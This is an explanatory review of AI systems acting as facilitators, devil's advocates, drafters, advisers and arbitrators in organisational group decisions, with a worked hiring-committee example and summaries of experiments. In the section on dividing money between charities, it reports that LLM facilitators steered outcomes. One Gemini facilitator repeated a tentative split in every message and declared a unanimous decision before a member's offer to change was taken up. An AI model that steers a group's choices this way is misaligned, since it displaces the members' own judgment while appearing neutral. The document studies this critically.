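# AI mediators and arbitrators in organisational decisions: design options and failure modes

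## What an AI can be asked to do in a group decision

Organisations make many decisions in groups such as hiring panels, budget committees, project teams and boards. Some of these groups now include a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read and write it. The LLM may keep the agenda, argue against the favourite option, write the compromise, recommend a choice or, in a few cases, make the choice. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (Jannach, Delić and colleagues, 2025) traces research on software for group decisions back to the 1980s. But the chat-based recommenders that came before LLMs mostly collected reactions and added up ratings, and they did not take part in the conversation.

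As an example, a committee of three must choose between candidates A, B and C for a post. Its members are the head of department, who chairs it, a senior colleague, and a junior analyst who will work under whoever gets the job. All the members have read the same CVs. The head prefers A and says so early. Only the analyst has heard, from a former colleague of A's, that half of A's last team left within a year. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses much the same setting in the laboratory, with three people choosing the best applicant while an LLM takes part in the discussion.

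### Why groups decide badly without help

Without intervention, this committee will probably choose A. Group members tend to discuss the facts that everybody already has, and only one person knows the fact about A's team. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, where members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) lists biased information sharing among the recurring failures of groups, along with unequal participation, where a few people do most of the talking, and premature consensus, where the group settles on the favourite before anyone has tested it.

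The analyst's silence has another cause. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) explains it through what social psychologists call compliance, in which a person agrees in public but still disagrees in private, to avoid trouble with people who hold power over them. This looks like support to the chair, although nobody has changed their mind.

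The traditional remedies have weaknesses. The committee could appoint one member as devil's advocate to argue against A. But people in that role struggle to argue points they do not believe, according to research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), and Lee and colleagues add that devil's advocates risk ostracism when they challenge powerful people. Anonymous comments do little in a group of three, where everyone can guess who wrote what. A professional facilitator would help, but, as Parisi and colleagues point out, hardly anyone hires one for a five-minute meeting. An AI is cheap enough to use in a meeting that short, and it has no career to put at risk by disagreeing.

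### The roles, from least authority to most

A facilitator manages the group's discussion but doesn't propose a decision. In the hiring case, it would keep time, notice that the analyst has said nothing, and ask whether anyone knows something about the candidates that isn't in their CVs. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) limited its LLM facilitator to this role and ruled out recommendations so that the group would keep its sense of owning the decision.

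An AI devil's advocate argues against the option the group is settling on. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the model only has to state the current consensus, select another candidate who can rival the group's choice and give strong reasons for that rival, all in at most 75 words. It must not invent facts about the applicants.

A simulator gives the committee something to react to before it decides. An LLM might write out the first six months under each candidate, or answer questions as the team that would report to the new hire. In the second use it is a simulated stakeholder, an LLM instructed to answer as a particular person, role or group would. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) presents an agent of this kind that speaks for an absent group in a discussion. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes a similar system, which reconstructs people who missed a meeting so that others can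 question them. The answers are guesses presented as the absent people's own testimony, and the committee has no quick way to check them.

A drafter writes a common-ground statement, a text that most or all members can endorse. Here it might read "offer the post to B, with a review after six months". *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, in detail. One language model writes many candidate statements from the participants' written opinions, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The winner of this simulated election goes back to the participants, who can criticise or reject it. Even so, whoever writes the first draft has a good deal of influence over what people end up amending.

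An AI adviser recommends an option, such as hiring candidate B, and gives its reasons. People start to question the AI's standing when it takes on this role. Participants in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) liked the idea of an AI "strategic advisor", but several questioned its legitimacy in decisions. One said its authority was limited because an AI cannot take responsibility for what it suggests. The same detachment had made it seem neutral when it was only organising other people's views.

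An AI judge decides which side of an argument is right or which option is better. The head argues for A, the senior colleague argues for B, and the model decides between them. In another variant, it scores all three candidates against fixed criteria. *Who Does What?* (2026), a catalogue of the roles that researchers have assigned to LLMs in decision-making, calls that variant a "criteria applicator" and cites fourteen works for it. It cites eleven for a "consensus generator", which pools opinions or helps a group agree, but only two for a role that supports minority opinions. Researchers seem to have been more interested in scoring and agreement than in dissent.

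An AI that votes has a share in the decision even if it persuades nobody. Jannach and colleagues describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which an agent joined a group as an equal member, gave its assessments, discussed and voted. How much one vote matters depends on the size of the group. If four people and one AI are choosing between two finalists, the AI's vote matters only when the people split two against two. With two people and one AI, the AI's vote decides the outcome whenever the people disagree.

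A binding arbitrator makes the whole decision. The committee members submit their cases, and the system's choice of candidate is final.

This order reflects formal authority, which may not match actual influence. Parisi and colleagues had groups divide money between charities, with LLM facilitators that ran the discussion but had no vote. The facilitators still shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, while measured agreement within the groups did not significantly improve. A persuasive adviser may likewise settle a question on which a voting member would have lost. The middle of the order is also debatable. The drafter could arguably rank below the simulator, since everyone can at least read the draft and object.

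### Process, audience and refusal

Two systems with the same label can differ a great deal, and three questions bring out most of the difference.

An AI in a group decision can shape the process, the content or the outcome. Designers often intend it to shape only the process, but it ends up shaping the content or outcome as well. The instructions in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* bar the model from judging which attributes of an applicant matter. But they also tell it to pick a rival applicant and argue strongly for them, which it can hardly do without some view of which attributes matter. Timekeeping is about as close to pure process as these systems come, while even summarising shapes the content because it involves choosing what to leave out.

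An AI facilitator can address the whole group or one member privately. For example, it could ask the analyst, in front of the head of department, whether anything is missing, or it could send the analyst the same question privately. *Can You Say This for Me?* reviews earlier research that found private prompts more effective and better received than public ones. It also reports that a very prominent agent can suppress people's critical thinking and leave them feeling less needed. But if all three members privately ask the same model whom to hire, they may get the same answer and mistake it for independent agreement.

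Can people refuse the output, and which people? "The group can ignore it" often means that the chair can ignore it.

| Role | Mainly shapes | Usual audience | How the group can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Process | Everyone, or one quiet member | Ignore the prompt or switch the system off |
| Devil's advocate | Content | Everyone | Leave the objection unanswered |
| Simulator | Content | Whoever asked, or everyone | Disregard the forecast |
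| Drafter | Content and the wording of the outcome | Everyone | Amend the text or vote it down |
| Adviser | Outcome, by persuasion | One person or everyone | Choose another option |
| AI judge | Outcome, by verdict | Both sides | Ignore the verdict, unless members agreed beforehand to follow it |
| Voting member | Outcome, by one vote | Everyone | Outvote it |
| Binding arbitrator | Outcome | The parties | Challenge the decision, usually on narrow grounds |

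Many organisations rely on a person's power to refuse the AI's output as their main safeguard. They call this "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. Its weak point is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when it is wrong. For example, if an AI ranks sixty applicants and the head of department approves the top three without opening a file, a human has approved the ranking but has not checked it.

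### Mediation and arbitration

A mediator helps disagreeing parties reach a position they accept. An arbitrator hears the sides and decides between them, and in law that decision, called the award, binds them. Mediation produces a settlement only if the parties consent to its terms at the end. Parties to an arbitration consent to the procedure at the start and are then bound by the result, even if they dislike it.

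Suppose the head and the senior colleague are deadlocked over whether to appoint A or B. An AI mediator would ask each of them what the post is for and perhaps find that they want different jobs done. An AI arbitrator would read both cases and choose B. Misunderstanding the senior colleague does little harm in mediation, because they can say no, but in arbitration the error goes straight into the decision.

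AI researchers use "mediation" more loosely than this. Lee and colleagues apply the word to a system that takes a junior member's private message, rewords it and posts it as its own opinion. They state that this neither facilitates a dialogue nor resolves a dispute. Tessler and colleagues use the word in a more ordinary sense, since their AI mediator writes statements for the participants to approve.

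The classical picture also assumes two independent parties, such as two companies, and a third party that neither controls. Most of these assumptions fail inside a single organisation. The head of department may write the analyst's appraisal, so the analyst may accept the AI's compromise out of the same deference that kept them quiet in the first place. Consent to arbitration is just as doubtful if management announces that the AI will settle such disputes.

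The AI's independence as a third party is also doubtful, because the employer pays for it, sets its permissions and may be able to read what people ask of it. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) says that administrators of Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside the chat software Slack, can view a log of everything it has done and who requested each task. Such a log is sensible for security, but it would make it hard for employees to confide in an AI mediator about their boss.

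An AI's internal ruling, such as a decision that B gets the job, is also normally not an award that a court would enforce. It holds for as long as management backs it, so a manager can turn a piece of advice into an order or quietly drop a ruling. The losing side also has to keep working with the winning side, so a fast decision that leaves the analyst feeling unheard can do more harm here than it would between two companies that need never deal with each other again.

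### What is in use in December 2026

Shared assistants in workplace chat and meeting software are the everyday case, and most of them rank near the bottom of the order of authority. According to Microsoft, Facilitator, its assistant for Teams meetings, checks for an agenda, prompts participants to set goals if it finds none, runs a timer, takes notes that everyone can edit, and summarises key decisions and open questions. It also tags an absent colleague in the meeting chat when people mention them several times. In its update of 4 December 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended the note-taking to phones and meeting rooms and described agents in chats, channels and meetings as "digital teammates".

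Only organisers and presenters can switch Facilitator on or off during a meeting, and switching it off leaves the existing notes in place. An organisation's administrators decide whether to allow it, and Microsoft states that nobody can customise its settings. In the hiring committee, the analyst could therefore correct the notes but might not be able to stop the note-taking.

Microsoft and Google differ in who sees the AI's answers. According to Microsoft, everyone in a meeting sees the questions put to Facilitator and its replies, whereas Copilot, the company's personal assistant, answers one user privately. Google's Ask Gemini in Meet lists takeaways, decisions and action items, and 9to5Google (2025) reports that nobody else on the call sees the response. In January 2026, Google extended it from Enterprise customers to the cheaper Business Standard plan (Google, 2026). Google says that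 users of Google Chat also question Gemini in their own sessions. Two members of a committee can therefore leave the same meeting with different AI-written lists of what it decided.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in beta in June 2026, acts more like a member of the group. Everyone in a Slack channel shares one Claude and can see what it is working on, though users can also message it privately. An optional "ambient" setting has it flag information and follow up stalled threads without being asked. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes how, by August, it could follow a conversation and decide when to take part. Anthropic's product head Cat Wu told Fortune (2026) that everyone in a channel can "jump in, engage, and steer it". OpenAI is phasing out a rival product, ChatGPT group chats. Since 9 July 2026 nobody has been able to create or join one, although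 some existing chats still work (OpenAI, *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*).

These companies present their tools mainly as help with notes, time and tasks, but a group can easily use them as advisers too. Facilitator answers open-ended questions in the meeting chat, so a committee member can ask it "which of the three looks strongest?"

The other roles exist mainly in experiments. Jannach and colleagues report a review of 53 studies of conversational agents for groups, which found that most researchers had tested them in controlled laboratory settings, as short interventions aimed at a single problem. AI devil's advocates, drafters of common ground and judges between two arguments are still roughly at that stage. The roles at the top of the order, however, have a few real cases. The AAA-ICDR, a large American arbitration body, offers an AI arbitrator for certain construction disputes, and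 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board.

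## Helping a group share what its members know

A committee can choose the wrong person even when its members collectively know every fact they need, because no single member knows them all. A facilitator can try to bring those facts out. Researchers have tested LLMs as facilitators in live text chats with more than 3,600 people. The LLMs usually changed how the groups talked, but whether they improved the decisions depended heavily on the task and on how the researchers defined success.

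### A hidden profile in numbers

Suppose the hiring committee has another post to fill and three new candidates, A, B and C. It assesses each on ten attributes, such as teaching or fundraising, and wants the candidate with the most strengths. All three members know about the same four attributes. Each member also knows about two that nobody else does, perhaps from a reference or having worked with the candidate.

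| Candidate | Strengths everyone can see | Known only to the head | Known only to the senior colleague | Known only to the analyst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The head sees three strengths in A, four in B and two in C, and so favours B. The senior colleague sees three in A, two in B and four in C, and favours C. The analyst sees three in A and two in each of the others, and favours A. If they vote now, each candidate gets one vote, although A has seven strengths and the others have four each.

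The committee can get this right without sharing everything. Everyone will favour A if the analyst mentions the two strengths of A that no one else knows. The head will then count five for A against four for B, and the senior colleague five for A against four for C.

Sharing can also make matters worse. If the analyst keeps quiet while the head mentions B's two private strengths and the senior colleague mentions C's two, all three members will count four strengths for B, four for C and three for A. The group has shared four new facts, but the only person who favoured A no longer has a reason to. Real groups are prone to this because, according to research reviewed in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already like.

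### A facilitator that decides when to speak

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* gave 138 groups of three strangers a tighter version of this problem. The best candidate for a professorship had four "exceptional" ratings, and the two rivals had three each. One member's initial information favoured the best candidate, while the other two members' information each favoured a different rival. One of those two had to hear three specific facts, from both colleagues, before the best candidate came out ahead. The researchers told everyone that the right choice was the candidate with the most exceptional ratings and promised each member a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for that person.

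A third of the groups had no facilitator. Another third had an LLM that wrote to the whole group, and in the remaining third each member had an LLM that wrote only to them. The facilitator worked in five steps:

1. Every 10 seconds, the software checks the chat for a new message from a participant. If there is none, it waits.
2. If there is one, an evaluator model (GPT-5) reads the conversation and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. A summary scores higher when people are discussing several things at once or repeating themselves. A nudge scores higher when somebody has said nothing for the last eight to ten lines, or has spoken only in generalities. A devil's-advocate message scores higher when everyone agrees quickly and nobody objects. All three score lower at the very start, or when the group has just had a message of the same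 kind.
3. The software compares the highest score with a threshold of 70. The scoring guide labels 60 to 70 as "moderate need" and 80 to 100 as "strong need", so in practice the facilitator stays silent unless the need looks strong.
4. If the score is above 70, a second model, also GPT-5 but with different instructions, writes the message.
5. Before posting it, the software checks the chat once more. If somebody has typed in the meantime, it throws the message away and starts again from the latest version of the conversation.

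In the hiring committee, the head and the senior colleague might spend eight messages comparing B and C while the analyst types only "sounds fine". The evaluator might then score a summary at 55, a nudge at 85 and a devil's-advocate message at 40. The second model would then ask the analyst, by name, whether they know anything about the candidates that the group hasn't discussed. The nudge succeeds if the analyst replies with the two private facts about A.

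The facilitator never saw the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the best candidate. But the version that wrote to the whole group had a list of which attributes each member had information about, so it could detect, for example, that one participant knew about teaching and had not mentioned it. An ordinary meeting assistant would not have such a list unless somebody wrote one.

Besides organising what the group had said, the model was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned so far for each candidate. The right candidate was defined as the one with the most exceptional ratings, so each summary showed who was ahead on the information shared. Few real committees have agreed on a rule that would let software score their options this way.

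### More agreement, and how much more accuracy?

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the best candidate. With a facilitator, whether its messages were public or private, 26 of 46 groups did so in each case (56.5%). The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either facilitator as without one (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). The experiment is good evidence that the facilitator helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

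A group succeeded only if it voted unanimously for the best candidate, and most of the gain came from more groups reaching unanimity. The paper's odds ratios for unanimity imply that 23 groups voted unanimously without a facilitator, 37 with private messages and 38 with public ones. Of these, 65%, 70% and 68% respectively chose the best candidate. Unanimous votes for a wrong candidate therefore also rose, from 8 groups without a facilitator to 11 with private messages and 12 with public ones.

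A deadlocked committee may still welcome that trade-off. But many committees decide by majority, and this experiment counted a two-to-one vote for the best candidate as a failure. The headline figures may therefore overstate the benefit for committees that don't need unanimity.

The transcripts only partly support the idea that the groups did better because they pooled more information. Groups whose facilitator sent public messages revealed an average of 2.3 of the best candidate's six private attributes, against 1.7 without a facilitator. With private messages the average was 1.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from no facilitation. At least two members had heard enough to work out who was best in 23 groups with public messages, 18 with no facilitator and only 13 with private messages. Yet groups with private messages made as many correct decisions as those with public messages.

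The researchers suggest that private messages helped people act on limited knowledge, for example by repeating facts that went against their first choice. The messages may instead have mainly pushed people to agree, with some groups agreeing on the best candidate because one member had favoured that candidate from the beginning. Both kinds of facilitation raised the number of messages expressing agreement by nearly 60%. There are too few groups in each category to tell which explanation is right.

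Participants rated the public facilitator higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, with the largest difference on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with a private facilitator disliked that it told each member something different. These ratings conflict with the earlier finding that private prompts are better received, although that research compared only nudges, while this facilitator also summarised and argued. Private messages did have one advantage over no facilitation, roughly halving how often groups repeated facts everyone already knew.

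Nearly everyone saw a summary, and most people also saw a devil's-advocate message. Each facilitator could send all three kinds of message, so the experiment cannot show which kind was responsible for the results. Only separate experiments on AI dissent can isolate the effect of the objections.

The setting also made the facilitator's job easier. The participants were strangers who typed to each other for about eight minutes, so nobody had a boss in the chat or a reputation to protect. The task had a right answer, which most hiring decisions lack. The researchers did not compare the LLM with a trained human facilitator, so the result shows only that it was better than having no facilitator.

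### Why more facts did not help another set of groups

An earlier experiment had less encouraging results. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* put 1,475 people in 281 groups, each with five decision-makers who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. With one point added for each good fact and one subtracted for each bad one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only about half of the facts, and Myloria scored highest on every member's sheet.

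Some groups had no help, and some saw a single written reminder to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant with no special training or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds.

The LLM did get groups to share more facts. Its groups mentioned on average 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, while human facilitators made no significant difference. In 61% of the LLM's groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. One likely reason is that the LLM addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. People may hesitate to point out that a stranger hasn't spoken.

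The decisions did not improve. Of the groups with an LLM, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups with no help, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with one as large as the 24-point gain in the hiring experiment.

The facilitator supplied a few more facts, but the groups' trouble lay in using the facts they already had. If each group had chosen by counting the good and bad facts raised in its own discussion, 60% of the groups without help and 63% of those with an LLM would have chosen Eldoron, far more than actually did in either case. The groups' choices were much more strongly associated with what they had heard about Myloria, the early favourite, than with what they had heard about Eldoron.

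The two experiments differed in so many ways that no single explanation is secure.

| | *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* | *Bringing Everyone to the Table* |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Three people | Five people |
| Preferences at the start | Each member's information favours a different candidate, and one of these is the best | Every member's information favours the same wrong city |
| Rule for the best option | Participants know it | Participants have to judge for themselves |
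| Pay | Bonus for a correct unanimous vote | Flat fee |
| When the LLM speaks | When a score passes 70 | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addresses it |
| Devil's-advocate messages | Yes | No |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| What counts as the group's choice | A unanimous vote | The choice that a majority of members report |

The starting preferences probably matter most. In the hiring task, one person in each group had a reason to argue for the best candidate from the start, and the disagreement gave everyone else a reason to ask why. In the city task, nobody had a reason to argue for Eldoron, and all five members could open the discussion by agreeing with each other. A facilitator that only asks for more information does little to disturb such agreement. The scoring rule must also have helped, since a tally is immediately useful to people who know they should count exceptional ratings,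 but not to people weighing humid weather against friendly residents.

The results also conflict less than they seem to from the headline numbers. Most of the gain in the hiring experiment came from more agreement, but in the city experiment all but 27 of the 281 groups reported a unanimous decision, so the facilitator had almost no room to increase agreement. An LLM did little in either experiment to raise the chance that a choice the group agreed on was the right one. The comparison is imperfect, because members of the city groups reported the group's decision, while members of the hiring groups each voted separately. Even so, neither result gives a manager much reason to expect that an AI facilitator will stop a committee from confidently agreeing on the wrong person.

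### Learning when to stay quiet

The people choosing a city rated the LLM as more distracting than the human facilitators, and some complained that it rushed them or broke the flow of the conversation. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the humans. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to have an LLM learn when to speak. Their evidence comes from real groups, although a model did the judging during the learning stage.

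The researchers first recorded 144 groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity, with an LLM facilitator that followed instructions the researchers had written for each task. One model then extracted lessons from the transcripts and participants' feedback, and a curator model turned the lessons into a list of rules. At sampled moments in other conversations, a judge model compared what the facilitator would do under the new and previous lists, without being told which was which. The researchers had already adjusted the judge until it agreed reasonably well with human raters. The list started empty and ended with 53 rules.

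Many of the rules restrain the facilitator. It should stay silent while members are exchanging messages quickly, wait when one member has just asked another a question, and not reopen anything the group has settled. When it does speak, it should preferably ask one person one focused question.

The researchers then ran the new facilitator with another 154 groups. It sent about 25% fewer messages and used 29% fewer words than the hand-written versions. Participants reported less friction and anger, averaging 1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60. The groups did about as well at their tasks, though they did slightly worse on every measure of agreement. For example, 83.8% of them agreed on a charity, compared with 88.2% of the earlier groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

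These results are suggestive at best for a hiring committee. The researchers recruited the two sets of groups at different times and did not assign people to them at random, and people in the later set expected less from AI facilitators beforehand. Every group had a facilitator, so there was no comparison with groups that had none. No task gave decisive facts to only some members, so the experiment cannot show whether a quieter facilitator draws out what people know. It might do worse at that, because it could leave the analyst alone.

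### Dividing $7,200 between charities

A decision with no right answer can't be judged on accuracy, but it carries a different risk. Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such decisions with 879 participants and $7,200 of real donations. In each round, a group of three people saw three charities drawn from a list of nine. Each person privately divided a budget between the charities, discussed them with the group in a five-minute text chat, and then privately divided the budget again. Each group completed three rounds, each under a different condition, in random order. The more closely a group agreed, the more its split counted towards the final donations, which gave everyone a reason to seek agreement.

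The first study, with 204 people, compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) that were told little more than to help the group agree on a split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation styles against having no facilitator. In one style, Gemini summarised the discussion. In the other, it watched for six common problems, such as one person dominating or everybody agreeing without giving reasons, and usually responded with a question.

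Neither style significantly improved agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average agreement score rose during the discussion by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. A facilitator had little room to improve on the unfacilitated discussions, because their median final score was 100, so at least half of them ended with three identical splits. The charity experiment can't rule out that an AI facilitator might be more useful to a group whose members really disagree or hold different information.

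Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Those who chose the summariser liked its recaps, and those who chose the questioner said it made them think harder. People who had said beforehand that the outcome mattered to them were especially unlikely to prefer the discussion without AI. Those who did prefer no AI mostly said the group already agreed and needed no help, which the agreement scores support.

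People did not seem to mind a talkative facilitator. In the first study, when Gemini was facilitating, the three people in a chat typed about 116 words between them and Gemini wrote about 539. GPT-5 mini wrote an even larger share of the words. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote less than half as much as either of them, and participants liked it least of the three.

### How a summary can move money

A facilitator steers a group when the way it runs the discussion changes what the group decides, even if nobody intended the change. The clearest case in the charity experiment was the Global Fund for Women. Compared with having no facilitator, its average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioner and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. Such a shift would not show up in the agreement scores, because three people can agree just as closely on one split as on another.

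After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues proposed that the cause is repetition. Someone suggests an unusual split, perhaps without much conviction, and the facilitator restates it in tidy percentages while summing up. The suggestion then looks like an official proposal, and the others adjust from it instead of from their own first thoughts. Psychologists call such a starting number an anchor.

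One transcript from the first study shows how this might happen. Three people had to divide money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One proposed giving each animal charity 40% and the orphans 20%. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits and asked whether the group wanted to leave anything for the orphans. The first person then said 50% for each animal charity would be fine too. After that, Gemini repeated the 50/50/0 split in every message, asking each member in turn whether they were comfortable with it, and soon declared a unanimous decision without anyone having taken up the second person's offer to change.

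One member had tentatively proposed the split, and Gemini twice asked whether anyone wanted to keep a share for the orphans. All three people preferred animals, so they might well have made the same decision without Gemini. Still, its recaps turned the tentative split into the option that the others had to accept or resist. A drafting system such as the Habermas Machine asks members to approve its text, whereas a running summary enters the conversation without their approval.

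Restating proposals doesn't fully explain the results. If it were the main cause, the summariser should have moved the Global Fund for Women's share the most, but the questioner did. Repetition could explain why shares moved more for charities that people disagreed about, since there are more unusual proposals to repeat, but not why the fund lost money. A direct test would be to have the facilitator repeat a random selection of proposals, then check which ones the groups adopted.

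The shifts also need to be interpreted with some caution. The researchers had planned to test agreement and ask about preferences, and they describe the steering analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two styles of facilitation, there were eighteen chances for a shift to appear by luck. The reported result for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons, but because the researchers did not set out to test it, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

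One rule that Liu and colleagues obtained is to ask a question instead of offering numbers that could anchor the group. This looks like a sensible precaution, but they did not test whether it reduces steering. A human chair could do something similar today by asking members to write down their own split before the AI summarises anyone else's.

### Feeling included and being included

Many participants in the charity experiment praised the AI for including people. In the second study, those who preferred the summariser made 90 such comments, and those who preferred the questioner made 106. But the number of messages varied about as much from member to member with a facilitator as without one, and people sent slightly fewer messages overall, 14 per discussion instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

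That phrase may be a little too strong. After each round, the researchers asked all participants whether they had felt heard, and the average was 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with it, so the typical participant felt no more included with AI. The praise came from people explaining why they had liked a facilitator, and those who preferred not to have one did not mention inclusion. A safer claim is that some people credit an AI with fairness that neither the chat records nor the ratings show.

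The city experiment had the opposite pattern. The LLM did bring in more of the quiet members, since every member shared a new fact in more of the groups. But people in those groups were no more likely than others to say they had been able to contribute or influence the decision, and some people the LLM called on felt singled out. A company that judged its facilitator by a survey would have missed this improvement, and one that relied only on free-text comments would have inferred an improvement in the charity experiment that had not happened.

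Counting messages can also mislead. In the hiring committee, the analyst could send as many messages as the head and still never mention the two facts about A. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* found more correct decisions but no change in how evenly members shared the talking. Tracking who supplies new information is a better way to tell whether the group is using what its members know, but it takes more work because somebody has to know which facts are new.

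### What to measure

An organisation that tries out an AI facilitator should measure at least four things separately. If it averages them into one score, high satisfaction could hide a shift in where the money goes.

Measuring accuracy requires a task with a known answer. An organisation can write a practice case like the one with seven strengths for A, give it to some committees with the facilitator and some without, and count how many choose A. It should record unanimous votes for the wrong candidate separately from split votes, because a facilitator may reduce one of these failures while increasing the other. Real decisions are harder to score, because whether a new employee stays for two years depends on the manager, the pay and luck as well as on the quality of the choice.

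The facilitator's effect on the direction of the outcome matters most where there is no right answer, as with budgets. To measure it, the organisation can use the facilitator in a random half of its meetings and compare what each option receives with and without it. Each option has to be checked separately because gains for one charity or department cancel losses for another in an overall average. This method works for decisions that recur often. The charity experiment detected its shifts with 225 groups that each made three decisions, and a firm with a dozen budget meetings a year would miss shifts of that size. Such a firm would do better to read the transcripts and look for where a tentative number became the group's proposal.

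Measures of how much each participant speaks should include the AI, because Gemini wrote more than four-fifths of the words in some of the charity discussions. Message counts are easy to collect. Reviewers can also read a sample of transcripts to see who contributed new facts and whose suggestions the summaries repeated or left out.

Satisfaction is worth measuring because people will switch off a facilitator they dislike, but it is also the easiest of the four measures to raise without improving anything else. Participants in the charity experiment liked the wordier models best. Those who used Liu and colleagues' quieter facilitator reported less friction but rated it lower for making the discussion productive. A company that tuned its facilitator on ratings alone would probably end up with one that talks too much.

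## Raising objections and protecting dissenters

A facilitator can ask the analyst what they know about the candidates, but can't make it safe for them to answer in front of the head of department. An AI could instead raise objections itself, or pass on the analyst's objection anonymously. Both ideas build on the human devil's advocate, and decades of research on that role give some reason to expect problems.

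### What assigned dissent does among people

Management researchers have studied several ways of building disagreement into a decision. In devil's advocacy, somebody attacks the plan the group favours. In dialectical inquiry, they also argue for a different one. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects...*, report that past research found both methods better for group performance than relying on experts without conflict.

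The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with somebody who sincerely disagrees. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, people separated by partitions discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low sum, and all the messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one of these scripted members argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed that they were the person's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for them.

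Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Facing a devil's advocate therefore seems to have hardened their views.

In the later experiment, people discussed a management problem and then proposed solutions. The dissenter again made the same comments in every condition. People proposed more solutions only when nobody had asked the dissenter to disagree. A devil's advocate did not have this effect, even when everybody knew she really believed what the experimenter had asked her to argue. Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage with a role-player as they would with a real opponent, because they can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part. A role-player also doesn't show the courage of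 someone who disagrees on their own account.

Devil's advocacy still has some use. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favourite option, and Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that devil's advocacy reduces this bias, though less than real disagreement does. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, also found that groups of three whose members began with different preferences resisted the bias better than groups that used a devil's advocate.

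An LLM instructed to object is playing a role, and everyone in the group knows it. By Nemeth's reasoning, it should be bad at changing the majority's mind, but it might still help the person who already disagrees. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that the majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that a single challenger frees other people to speak even if the challenger is wrong. Researchers have tested AI dissenters for both effects.

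### Does an AI's objection improve the decision?

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) report an early test with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In the study, 350 people in 120 groups of up to three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw a separate AI model's prediction, discussed the case with the group and predicted again. The majority's final prediction counted as the group's decision, which the researchers could score against what the defendant actually did.

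Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, the LLM opposed either the majority's first prediction or the other AI's prediction. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The version that took part throughout checked each new message and replied only if the message both analysed the case and supported the position under attack.

Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that took part throughout and opposed the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than having no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 on a scale that adjusts for how hard each case was (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). Opposing the majority had no significant effect.

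This is thin evidence that an AI should challenge other AIs but not the majority. The positive result barely reached significance and could be due to chance, since four versions were tested. The direct comparison between the two targets fell just short of significance (p = 0.064), and only 17 groups had the version that opposed the majority throughout. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the other AI when it was wrong, which was one of the main reasons for trying this.

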